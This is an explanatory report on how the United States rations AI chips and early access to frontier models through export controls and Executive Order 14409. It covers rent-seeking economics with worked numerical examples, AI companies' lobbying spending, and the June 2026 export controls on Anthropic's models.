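# Rationing AI compute and model access by licence: effects on competition, subcontracting and new entrants

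## What is being rationed, and who hands out the rights?

Rationing means deciding who gets something when not everyone who wants it can have it. In AI policy, what is rationed may be specialised chips, permission to train or release a powerful model, or early use of a model that its developer keeps from the general public. Governments mostly ration through licences, which are permissions a firm must hold before it acts. AI companies also ration when they choose which customers may use a restricted model.

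Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count it as one of three technical inputs to AI, beside data and algorithms, and explain why governments turn to it first when regulating AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. A large cluster of them draws a noticeable amount of power, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them.

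A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes over time, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead among American developers. It says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

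In development, engineers design a model and train it on enormous amounts of data, which adjusts its internal numbers from random starting values to useful ones. In deployment, the developer puts the trained model to use, often running many copies at once for customers. A deployment right is permission to release a model, or to use one that is not open to everyone.

### Where access can be cut off

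Access can first be rationed when chips are bought. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips, and either owns them or rents time on them from a cloud company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, often decides whether buyers abroad can get them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China.

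Chips then need a building, land and a lot of electricity, and local opposition can block all three. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Regulators usually learn what a model can do only after training has finished, so they have used training compute as a stand-in for danger. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. He puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. He proposes introducing controls in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually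 wait for a regulator's approval, as rocket launch operators already do.

A regulator can also control whether a model is released. In Belfield's version, independent testers examine the finished model, and the regulator then authorises deployment or requires more tests and safeguards.

Finally, access to an existing model can be rationed. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers and the government together select "trusted partners", organisations that may use a restricted frontier model before, or instead of, the public.

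One regime could cover several of these points. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. A government could also combine these into a single licence. Belfield would link the points, so that a company that refused oversight of its training could not accumulate the chips.

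### The stated reasons

National security is the most common of the three public reasons given for rationing. Executive Order 14409 concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the chip rules are meant to keep large amounts of American compute from firms based in China and other restricted countries.

Another is safety in a broader sense. Smith argues that some harms from advanced AI could be severe enough to justify licensing, which sets rules before anything goes wrong, whereas liability law mostly applies afterwards.

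The remaining reason is fairness. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already subsidise compute for users outside the big technology companies, and they list equitable access among the goals that controlling compute could serve. Executive Order 14409 also reflects this aim to a small extent, directing officials to ease access to cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

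### Scarcity of things and scarcity made by rules

If a shortage would remain after the rationing rule was removed, the rule did not create it. The shortage of the most advanced chips and the power to run them probably would remain. Belfield wrote in 2024 that state-of-the-art AI chips were in short supply. He estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips (Nvidia's leading product a few years earlier) and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. He concluded that no start-up or academic group could raise the money. If he is right, much of the exclusion at the frontier comes from cost and scarcity, and licensing causes only part of it.

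Early access to a finished model is nearly the opposite case. Serving each extra customer takes some compute, but the model itself does not run out. Limiting access to a short list of trusted partners therefore creates most of the scarcity they benefit from.

Chip exports involve both regulatory limits and physical scarcity. Under the January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, a product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. A company that sold a million units of a chip in the United States could therefore send at most half a million to China and Macau. The rule creates that limit, but it also requires that exports not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. This condition makes sense only because capacity is physically short.

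Country lists create scarcity less visibly because they set no quantity. A further rule, which BIS released in November 2026, added five places to the roughly 40 countries for which exporters of advanced chips already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A buyer in a listed country has to wait for one more approval than a buyer elsewhere.

### Numerical licences and standards licences

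A numerical licence comes in a limited number or quantity, so granting one leaves less for other applicants. A standards licence is open to anyone who meets stated conditions, with no limit on how many the authority issues. A driving licence is a standards licence, while the right to use a band of radio spectrum is usually a numerical one. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, describes managing scarce resources such as spectrum, water and land as one of several functions of licensing, and notes that such licences often run for a fixed time.

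*Selection, Heterogeneity, and Entry in Professional Markets* also models an entry requirement and a cap on the number of firms as separate restrictions with separate effects on welfare. *Competition Law in Tourism*, on businesses such as short-term lodging, makes a similar distinction between authorisations, which can prevent, delay or discourage entry, and quotas, which also give existing operators profits above the competitive level, at consumers' expense. Neither work concerns AI, but the mechanism does not depend on the product. If demand grows and the number of permitted sellers cannot, existing sellers earn the extra profit.

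A standards licence can turn into a numerical one without any change in the law. Suppose an agency can finish ten reviews a year and 25 firms meet its conditions. Ten get their licence in the first year and 15 wait. If another 25 qualify the next year, 30 are waiting by the end of it. For applicants, this is a cap of ten licences a year. More generally, an agency with capacity *c* and *q* qualified applications a year issues whichever number is smaller, and once *q* exceeds *c* the queue grows by *q* − *c* each year. The agency also has to review applications in some order, whether by date, urgency or its own view of merit, and that order becomes an allocation rule that no legislature chose.

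Whether a queue would form for frontier models depends on staffing and on whether the regulator counts training runs or every release, since a company can release several models from one run. Belfield's figures suggest a small caseload of five to 20 training runs a year, because regulators could focus on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two frontier runs a year. Executive Order 14409 gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. If every review took the full 30 days, a team handling one model at a time would finish about 12 a year. That is within Belfield's range, so one team might not be enough.

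Smith worries about staffing, because expertise in machine learning sits mainly in industry and academia, and he thinks speed may be the most important attribute a regulator can have. There seems to be no published measurement of a backlog in AI model reviews, so the possibility that a backlog turns a standards licence into a numerical one remains a risk rather than a finding. Delay would be unusually damaging, though, because the frontier moves, and a firm whose approval arrives months late may hold permission to release a model that is no longer considered frontier.

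High standards can keep out new entrants, just as a slow licensing office can. The economists' paper on professional markets notes the risk that authorities set qualification thresholds too high and so protect existing producers. If only three companies can afford to meet a rule, it has in practice the same effect as limiting the number of licences to three.

The limit can also exist without a licence. Under de facto licensing, the law requires no licence, but firms still wait for official approval before acting. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of models. Even so, the Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, both call the American arrangement de facto licensing, partly because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.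 The framework behind the arrangement was still unpublished on 13 October 2026, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Applicants cannot plan to meet conditions they have not seen, so it is hard to call such a system a standards licence, whatever its purpose.

The distinction between standards licences and numerical licences matters for nearly every feared effect of rationing. Under a true standards licence, any new firm that pays to comply can enter, so nobody gains much by buying out or blocking a rival's application. Under a numerical licence, the right itself becomes valuable, so firms have reason to spend money on winning it, to charge outsiders for using it, and to keep the number of licences small.

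### Rent and the people around it

This extra value is called rent, which is income above what is needed to bring a resource into use. Here it is the extra profit from holding a scarce right. In a hypothetical example, if a licensed exporter could profitably sell a chip for $30,000 but buyers who cannot get one elsewhere will pay $40,000, the rent is $10,000.

An incumbent is a firm already in the market, such as OpenAI in frontier models. An entrant is a firm trying to get in, such as a start-up raising money for its first large training run.

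A designated group is the class of firms or people for whom a rule reserves rights. For example, BIS's November rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly (the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

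Subcontracting happens when a rights holder pays an outsider to do work the right covers. For example, a rural hospital with early access to a restricted model might hire a security company to run the model on its behalf.

### The main schemes

The schemes below differ in legal force. BIS's chip rules bind exporters, while American policy on models at the end of 2026 still rests largely on cooperation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord Trump and six technology executives signed in September is voluntary and centres on internal and external auditors.

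The November chip rule applies when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to firms based in restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a system of country tiers that the government never enforced.

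The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest among the proposals. It would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models that meet a set threshold (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would set that threshold and could change it over time (The News, *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*). Anthropic's draft bill would not require a licence. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

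| Scheme and status | What it rations | Who decides | Limit on the number? | Can the holder sell the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports to China and Macau (US rule, January 2026) | Certain advanced AI chips | BIS, case by case | Yes: 50% of the product's US shipments | Unclear |
| Chips for data centres serving restricted-country firms (US interim final rule, November 2026) | Advanced chips, above a compute threshold | BIS, case by case | No overall cap reported | Unclear |
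| Trusted-partner access (US executive order, June 2026; voluntary) | Early use of covered frontier models | Developers together with federal agencies | The order gives no number | The order has no provision on resale |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill in committee) | Development and distribution of advanced models | A new federal department | No number reported; a movable threshold | Unclear |
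| Pre-approved training runs (Belfield's proposal, 2024) | Large training runs, and the chips for them | National regulators | No fixed number; approval depends on risk | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft, 2026) | Nothing in advance; a court can halt a dangerous model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No licence to limit | Not applicable |

Only the first row contains an explicit numerical limit. The other licensing schemes set conditions or leave decisions to judgement, so how scarce the rights become will depend on how officials apply the rules.

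The last column is the least settled, and a formal ban on sale would not settle it entirely, because the owner of a licensed data centre can keep its chips and rent out time on them. This passes on much of the benefit without transferring the licence. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, which it released to stop restricted firms from getting around export controls in this way. The threshold counts both direct and indirect access.

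## How much is a scarce right worth, and how much is spent to win it?

Some invented numbers show how much rent a cap on computing time can create. Suppose buyers in one country pay for AI chips by the hour, and that their demand over a year follows

*P* = 6 − 0.04*Q*

where *P* is the price of an hour in dollars and *Q* is the number of hours in millions. Supplying an hour costs $2, however many hours suppliers provide.

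Without restrictions, competition holds the price at $2 an hour and buyers take 100 million hours a year. If the government caps the total at 60 million hours and gives a few firms the right to supply them, buyers bid the price up to 6 − 0.04 × 60 = $3.60. An hour still costs $2 to supply, so the firms earn a rent of $1.60 an hour, or $96 million a year.

The other 40 million hours are no longer sold. Buyers valued them at $2 to $3.60 each, an average of 80 cents above cost, so $32 million of value is lost, which economists call deadweight loss. Buyers are $128 million worse off in total, because they also pay an extra $96 million to the firms that hold the rights.

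| Cap (million hours) | Price per hour | Rent to the holders | Useful trade lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no effect) | $2.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 80 | $2.80 | $64 million | $8 million |
| 60 | $3.60 | $96 million | $32 million |
| 50 | $4.00 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 40 | $4.40 | $96 million | $72 million |

The rent peaks at a cap of 50 million hours, because below that the holders lose more from selling fewer hours than they gain from the higher price. Firms that already hold rights therefore have a reason to lobby for a somewhat smaller cap. Cutting it from 60 to 50 million hours would earn them $4 million more but cost buyers $22 million.

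The rent is also larger when buyers respond less to price, which gives firms more reason to compete for the right. If demand were *P* = 10 − 0.08*Q*, buyers would still take 100 million hours at $2, but a cap of 60 million would push the price to $5.20 and double the rent to $192 million. The trade economist Anne Krueger made the same point about import quotas in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974).

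### Four firms and one prize

If the government handed the rights to a firm that had done nothing to get them, the $96 million would only change hands. The trouble is that firms which know about a prize will spend money to win it. Gordon Tullock, one of the American economists who founded the study of rent-seeking, modelled this in 1980 as a kind of lottery. Each firm spends what it likes and gets no refund, and its chance of winning equals its share of everything the firms spend. If a firm spends *x* while its rivals together spend *y*, and the prize is worth *V*, its expected profit is

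*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

The firm raises its spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. If there are *n* equal firms, each faces rivals who together spend (*n* − 1) times what it does. Putting that into the condition gives each firm's spending:

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

With four firms and the $96 million prize, each spends 96 × 3/16, or $18 million, for a total of $72 million. Each firm has a one-in-four chance of winning $96 million, worth $24 million on average, so it expects to gain $6 million. A firm that cut its spending to $10 million while the others stayed at $18 million would expect to gain only $5 million. All four would do better if each spent $1 million, since their odds would be the same, but then any one could gain by spending more.

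The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats spending on lobbyists' offices in Washington as bids in such a lottery. A company that loses a contract or a tax provision to a rival does not get back what it spent on the office and staff.

The formula gives a smaller total when there are fewer rivals. Two firms would spend $48 million between them rather than $72 million, so a government could reduce the spending by drawing up a shortlist. Krueger saw that restricting who may compete saves resources but openly favours one group, whereas open competition looks fairer. Firms can also end up competing for a place on the shortlist. This matters for schemes that reserve rights for small firms or approved developers, because the designation itself becomes worth competing for.

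A higher-cost firm can also win the contest, which Palda (1999) counted as a separate loss in *Improper Selection of High-cost Producers in the Rent-Seeking Contest*. Suppose one of two rivals can supply an hour for $2 and the other for $2.50. The right is worth $96 million to the lower-cost firm and $66 million to the other. In Tullock's contest, each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what the prize is worth to it, so the higher-cost firm wins about 41% of the time. When it does, the country uses an extra $30 million of resources to supply the same 60 million hours. Palda adds that the loss grows if the higher-cost firm is the better lobbyist.

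### Which spending is waste

How much of the $72 million is a loss to society depends on how the four firms spend it. If they paid it to the Treasury as non-refundable application fees, taxpayers would gain what the firms lost, and the only loss would be the original $32 million. Economists call such a payment a transfer. If the firms spent the $72 million on lawyers, consultants and trips to the capital, the country would lose the other work those people could have done, and the total loss would be $104 million.

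Krueger thought that bribery uses up real resources, even though the official gains what the firm pays. If officials receive bribes on top of their salaries, more people will want to be officials, and they will spend years on qualifications or wait unemployed for an opening. The resources they use up competing for these jobs offset some of what officials gain from bribes.

She also described ways that firms compete for licences without paying officials. Governments often gave out import licences for industrial materials in proportion to each firm's factory capacity, so a firm with idle machines could still gain a larger share by building more. If officials allocated chips in proportion to data-centre capacity, AI firms would have the same reason to build data centres they did not need.

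When importers of consumer goods received licences in proportion to their applications, too many small wholesalers entered the trade, and each handled less than would have been efficient. Firms in both cases could compete for licences without breaking a law or hiring a lobbyist.

In 1975 Richard Posner, then a law professor at Chicago, went further than Tullock. He argued that firms competing for a monopoly spend its whole value trying to win it, so the full $96 million counts as a social cost, on top of the $32 million. His result depends on fairly strong conditions: anyone can join the contest, the cost of seeking influence does not rise as more firms seek it, and the spending produces nothing useful.

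Tullock's formula approaches Posner's answer as the number of rivals grows, since total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Ten firms would spend $86.4 million, and a hundred about $95 million. If any firm can enter, spending gets close to Posner's answer with far fewer firms. If taking part costs each firm $1 million, on top of what it spends to win, nine firms will enter, because a tenth would expect to lose money. Those nine would spend about $94 million in all, including the cost of taking part. So the difference between the two results depends mainly on whether outsiders can join the contest. Belfield expected only five to ten companies to be able to train frontier AI models, so Tullock's version with a handful of rivals seems the better guide there.

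### What economists have measured

Krueger, who gave rent-seeking its name, tried to find out how large the prizes were in two countries that tightly controlled imports.

Krueger added up the rents from several kinds of control in India in 1964. Import licences were the largest item. A government committee on corruption had reported that they were worth between 100% and 500% of their face value, but she cautiously valued them at 75% of that year's imports. The rest came from price-controlled goods such as steel and cement, rationed bank credit, railway services and public investment. The total was 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* puts the rents from import restrictions alone at 5.1% of national income. She left out the licences firms needed to invest because she had no sound basis for valuing them.

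She had better data for Turkey in 1968, covering a sample of goods that made up about 10% of imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. She allowed wholesalers a 50% mark-up on the cost after duties and attributed the remaining 1,404 million lira to the scarcity of licences. This was more than two and a half times what the goods cost on arrival. Since imports were about 6% of national income, she put the rents at roughly 15% of gross national product (GNP).

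These figures measure the size of the prizes. To estimate the waste, Krueger used a model in which workers leave farming to chase licences until the two activities pay the same on average. The rents then equal the farm wage multiplied by the number of people chasing them, so the whole rent is waste by construction. She admitted that it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe how competitive the chase was. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) therefore treats her estimate as an upper limit on rent-seeking, though it attributes the 7.3% to Turkey instead of India.

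*Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) also assumes that the cost of rent-seeking equals the rents. It covers controls on capital, labour and goods markets as well as trade, and puts the cost at 30–45% of Indian GNP for 1980–81. It is hard to believe that so much was spent on seeking favours. More plausibly, the controls created very large rents, and firms spent an unknown part of that amount competing for them.

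Evidence from licence lotteries comes closer to measuring the spending. The US Federal Communications Commission, which manages commercial radio spectrum, used to award licences after hearings that compared the applicants. Lotteries began to replace the hearings in 1981, and Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. Winners of cellular telephone licences could resell them, so people who did not intend to run a telephone network had reason to apply.

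Economists cite a 1993 article by Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels on the cost of rent-seeking in these lotteries as evidence that free licences lead to heavy spending on applications. In a lottery, researchers can in principle observe two of the quantities that Krueger could not. They can estimate spending from the number of applications and the cost of preparing each one, and the value of the prize from resale prices.

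Applicants in a lottery can together spend as much as the right is worth, even when each application is cheap. If entering a draw for the $96 million right cost $1,000, each extra application would be worth making until there were 96,000 of them, at a total cost of $96 million. This spending has little benefit to offset it, because the regulator learns nothing from the applications about who would run the best network. Officials who award AI licences on merit do learn something about the applicants, so the lottery evidence may overstate the waste there.

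In an experiment reported in *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent*, Öncüler and Croson had people in the United States and Turkey play a version of Tullock's contest in which the winner received the prize only with some probability. This prize resembles an AI right that a government might later withdraw. The players responded to changes in the contest in the directions the theory predicts, but they spent significantly more than the formula gives, as players in earlier experiments had.

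### Why so little money, then?

Companies usually appear to spend far less on lobbying than the theory predicts, a puzzle Tullock raised. The formula implies that companies competing for rents worth billions would spend billions, but they report spending millions.

Tullock's model offers one possible explanation for low lobbying spending. It includes an exponent *r* that sets how strongly spending affects a firm's odds, which then depend on *x<sup>r</sup>* instead of *x*. As long as *r* is not much above 1, each of *n* equal firms spends *r* times the amount in the simple formula. If *r* is 0.1, spending has only a weak effect on the decision, and the four firms spend $1.8 million each to win the $96 million prize. A small lobbying budget may therefore mean that officials decide mostly on other grounds, such as security or their own politics, in which case the waste is small even if the rent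 is large.

Another explanation is that firms often lobby for benefits they would have to share. If all four firms would benefit from a looser cap, each has a reason to let the other three pay for the campaign. Firms should therefore spend less on lobbying for a shared benefit than it is worth to them collectively. A firm lobbying for its own place on a list does not have this reason to hold back.

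Another possibility is that firms spend the money on something other than lobbying. Lobbying records would not include the surplus factories Krueger described, or a data centre built mainly to qualify for a larger allocation.

Another objection is that some of this spending is not waste, because it gives officials information they need to choose between applicants. A company that wants permission to release a model may pay for security tests that the regulator would otherwise have to run or go without. If $5 million of each firm's $18 million went on tests the regulator needed, the waste would be $52 million instead of $72 million. Rival lobbyists may also expose weaknesses in each other's claims.

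This is a good argument against counting every dollar as lost, but it has limits. Applicants choose which evidence to present, and they can keep spending to win well after officials have stopped learning anything new. Some firms can also afford to supply more information than others, so a start-up with a safer model but no policy staff may lose to a firm that can complete the application.

### Lobbying by AI companies in 2025 and 2026

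American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, which makes it possible to check whether the puzzle also appears in AI. The table gives this spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 | usually over 3 (Google alone) |
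| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | about 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Most of the 2025 column comes from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by a campaign group that wants less money in politics, and the Anthropic figure comes from Quartz (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and, for Nvidia, the campaign group Tech Oversight. The second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), except Meta's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and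 the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google's usual level comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

Lobbying spending has grown mostly at the companies that make frontier models or the chips for them. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta still spends the most, but the $5.9 million it spent in the third quarter was close to the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports for the same quarter a year earlier.

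One would expect this pattern if the new chip and model rules had created something worth lobbying for. Axios ties Anthropic's engagement with the administration to the export controls the Commerce Department put on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But these companies were also growing very fast, and young companies tend to open Washington offices as they grow.

These amounts are far smaller than the contest model would predict. Anthropic spent about $5.7 million in the first nine months of 2026. With four equal rivals, the simple formula predicts that much spending for a prize of about $30 million. Infobae reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, and an early or exclusive right to sell a frontier model would almost certainly be worth far more than $30 million to such a company. Similarly, Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, about $11,000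 for every dollar it spent on federal lobbying.

Lobbying totals leave out election money, which is much larger. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC that generally opposes AI regulation, had raised more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Tech Oversight counts more than $190 million from technology companies to super PACs for the 2026 midterms, compared with the $41.8 million Issue One counts for lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade groups in the first half of 2026. Even the $190 million would be only about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue at Meta, so counting election money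 only partly resolves the puzzle of why companies spend so little.

The filings are also an imprecise measure of lobbying. According to Infobae, Nvidia used a definition from tax law while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Infobae also puts Nvidia's 2025 total at $6 million, while Issue One puts it at $4.95 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Alphabet's 2025 total as $13.10 million, while Issue One gives $16.62 million. Fortune reports that Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, which may explain part of that gap.

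Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025.

A bigger difficulty is that a company reports one sum for everything it lobbies on, without separating what it spent to win or keep a scarce right. Infobae reports that Anthropic's topics for the third quarter of 2026 included children's online safety, chip export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. UA.News lists 6G networks and quantum computing among Nvidia's topics, and copyright among OpenAI's. There also seems to be no published estimate of what American chip licences or early-access rights are worth to their holders, so it is impossible to work out what fraction of the rent the companies are spending.

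The totals also don't measure results. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), spending does not prove that a company got favourable treatment, and listing a bill does not show whether the company supported it.

That last gap matters because much of this lobbying may aim to prevent restrictions. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, names federal rules on the release of new models as one of the main issues. It quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who thinks the companies are trying to deter regulation as much as to win government support. A company would report the same $1 million whether it spent the money to defeat a licensing bill, and so prevent the rent from existing, or to get onto an approved list and collect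 the rent.

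## How has the United States decided who may release and use frontier models since June 2026?

The United States has had an approved list of this kind since the summer of 2026, although Congress never passed a law creating it. Federal officials now have a say in which organisations may use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public can. In June, Anthropic withdrew a public model in response to a Commerce Department directive, and OpenAI delayed the public release of a model at the White House's request.

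### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave federal agencies until 1 August to work out the details. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process starts with a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.

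If a model is covered, the government can then have access to it for up to 30 days, and trusted partners are chosen jointly. Every step is formally optional.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no date for release to anyone else. News reports often described the period as a review before public release, which Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical legal analysis, treats as a misreading. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, the partners could have it by 1 October, and the developer could then keep it among them for a month or for three years without departing from the order. Press accounts suggest that officials first planned a 90-day period and cut it to 30 days to win over sceptical companies.

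The order doesn't define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one. It also ends with a clause, standard in executive orders, that gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A company that officials leave off the list therefore can't use the order to challenge them, and has no published criteria it could claim to have met.

### Eighteen days of export controls

According to Just Security, the courts would have quickly blocked a mandatory licensing scheme that no statute authorised. But export-control law already lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. The department also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

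The department used this power on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive covering Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released widely because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. The directive required any foreign person, in the United States or elsewhere, to have a licence from BIS to use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

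The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, including Americans. The law firm advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality, which suggests that many could not have separated their users by nationality at short notice.

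The official reason for the controls remains unclear. Anthropic believed that officials had misunderstood a possible "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way to get the model past its safeguards. On 26 June, officials cleared more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that he did not explain why the department had imposed the controls.

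One customer, Legion, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing Fable 5 did "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive.

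No judge therefore decided whether the export-control law covers the use of a model over the internet, the kind of question Legion had raised. The news outlet SAN compares the episode with the fight over encryption in the 1990s. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program, to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He won early rulings that code can be protected speech, but the government loosened its rules before the appeals court finished rehearing the case, so the court never issued a final ruling.

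In both disputes the government withdrew or loosened the restriction before a higher court had settled how far the government's power went. Officials could therefore issue another directive like the one of 12 June, and a company challenging it would have little precedent to rely on. AI companies may also have a weaker case than Bernstein did. SAN reports that some legal experts doubt whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

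Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the administration. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which the government usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic argued that this was retaliation for refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A federal judge in California found that the company would probably win on that claim and paused the designation. But in September, a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

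The Center for American Progress cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a reason to distrust the export controls. But the courts were not ruling on those controls, and the Commerce Department lifted them while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Lifting them so soon would be odd if the aim was to punish the company. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

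### GPT-5.6 and the question of approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. SAN reports that Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to get sign-off from other agencies before even the limited launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

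Accounts differ on how much power the government had over individual customers. OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which may mean only that officials received a list of names. The Guardian, as SAN quotes it, described the government as "approving access customer by customer". If officials could reject a partner, they were running a licensing system, whatever its legal form, but if OpenAI chose the partners and told officials afterwards, the company was rationing its own product.

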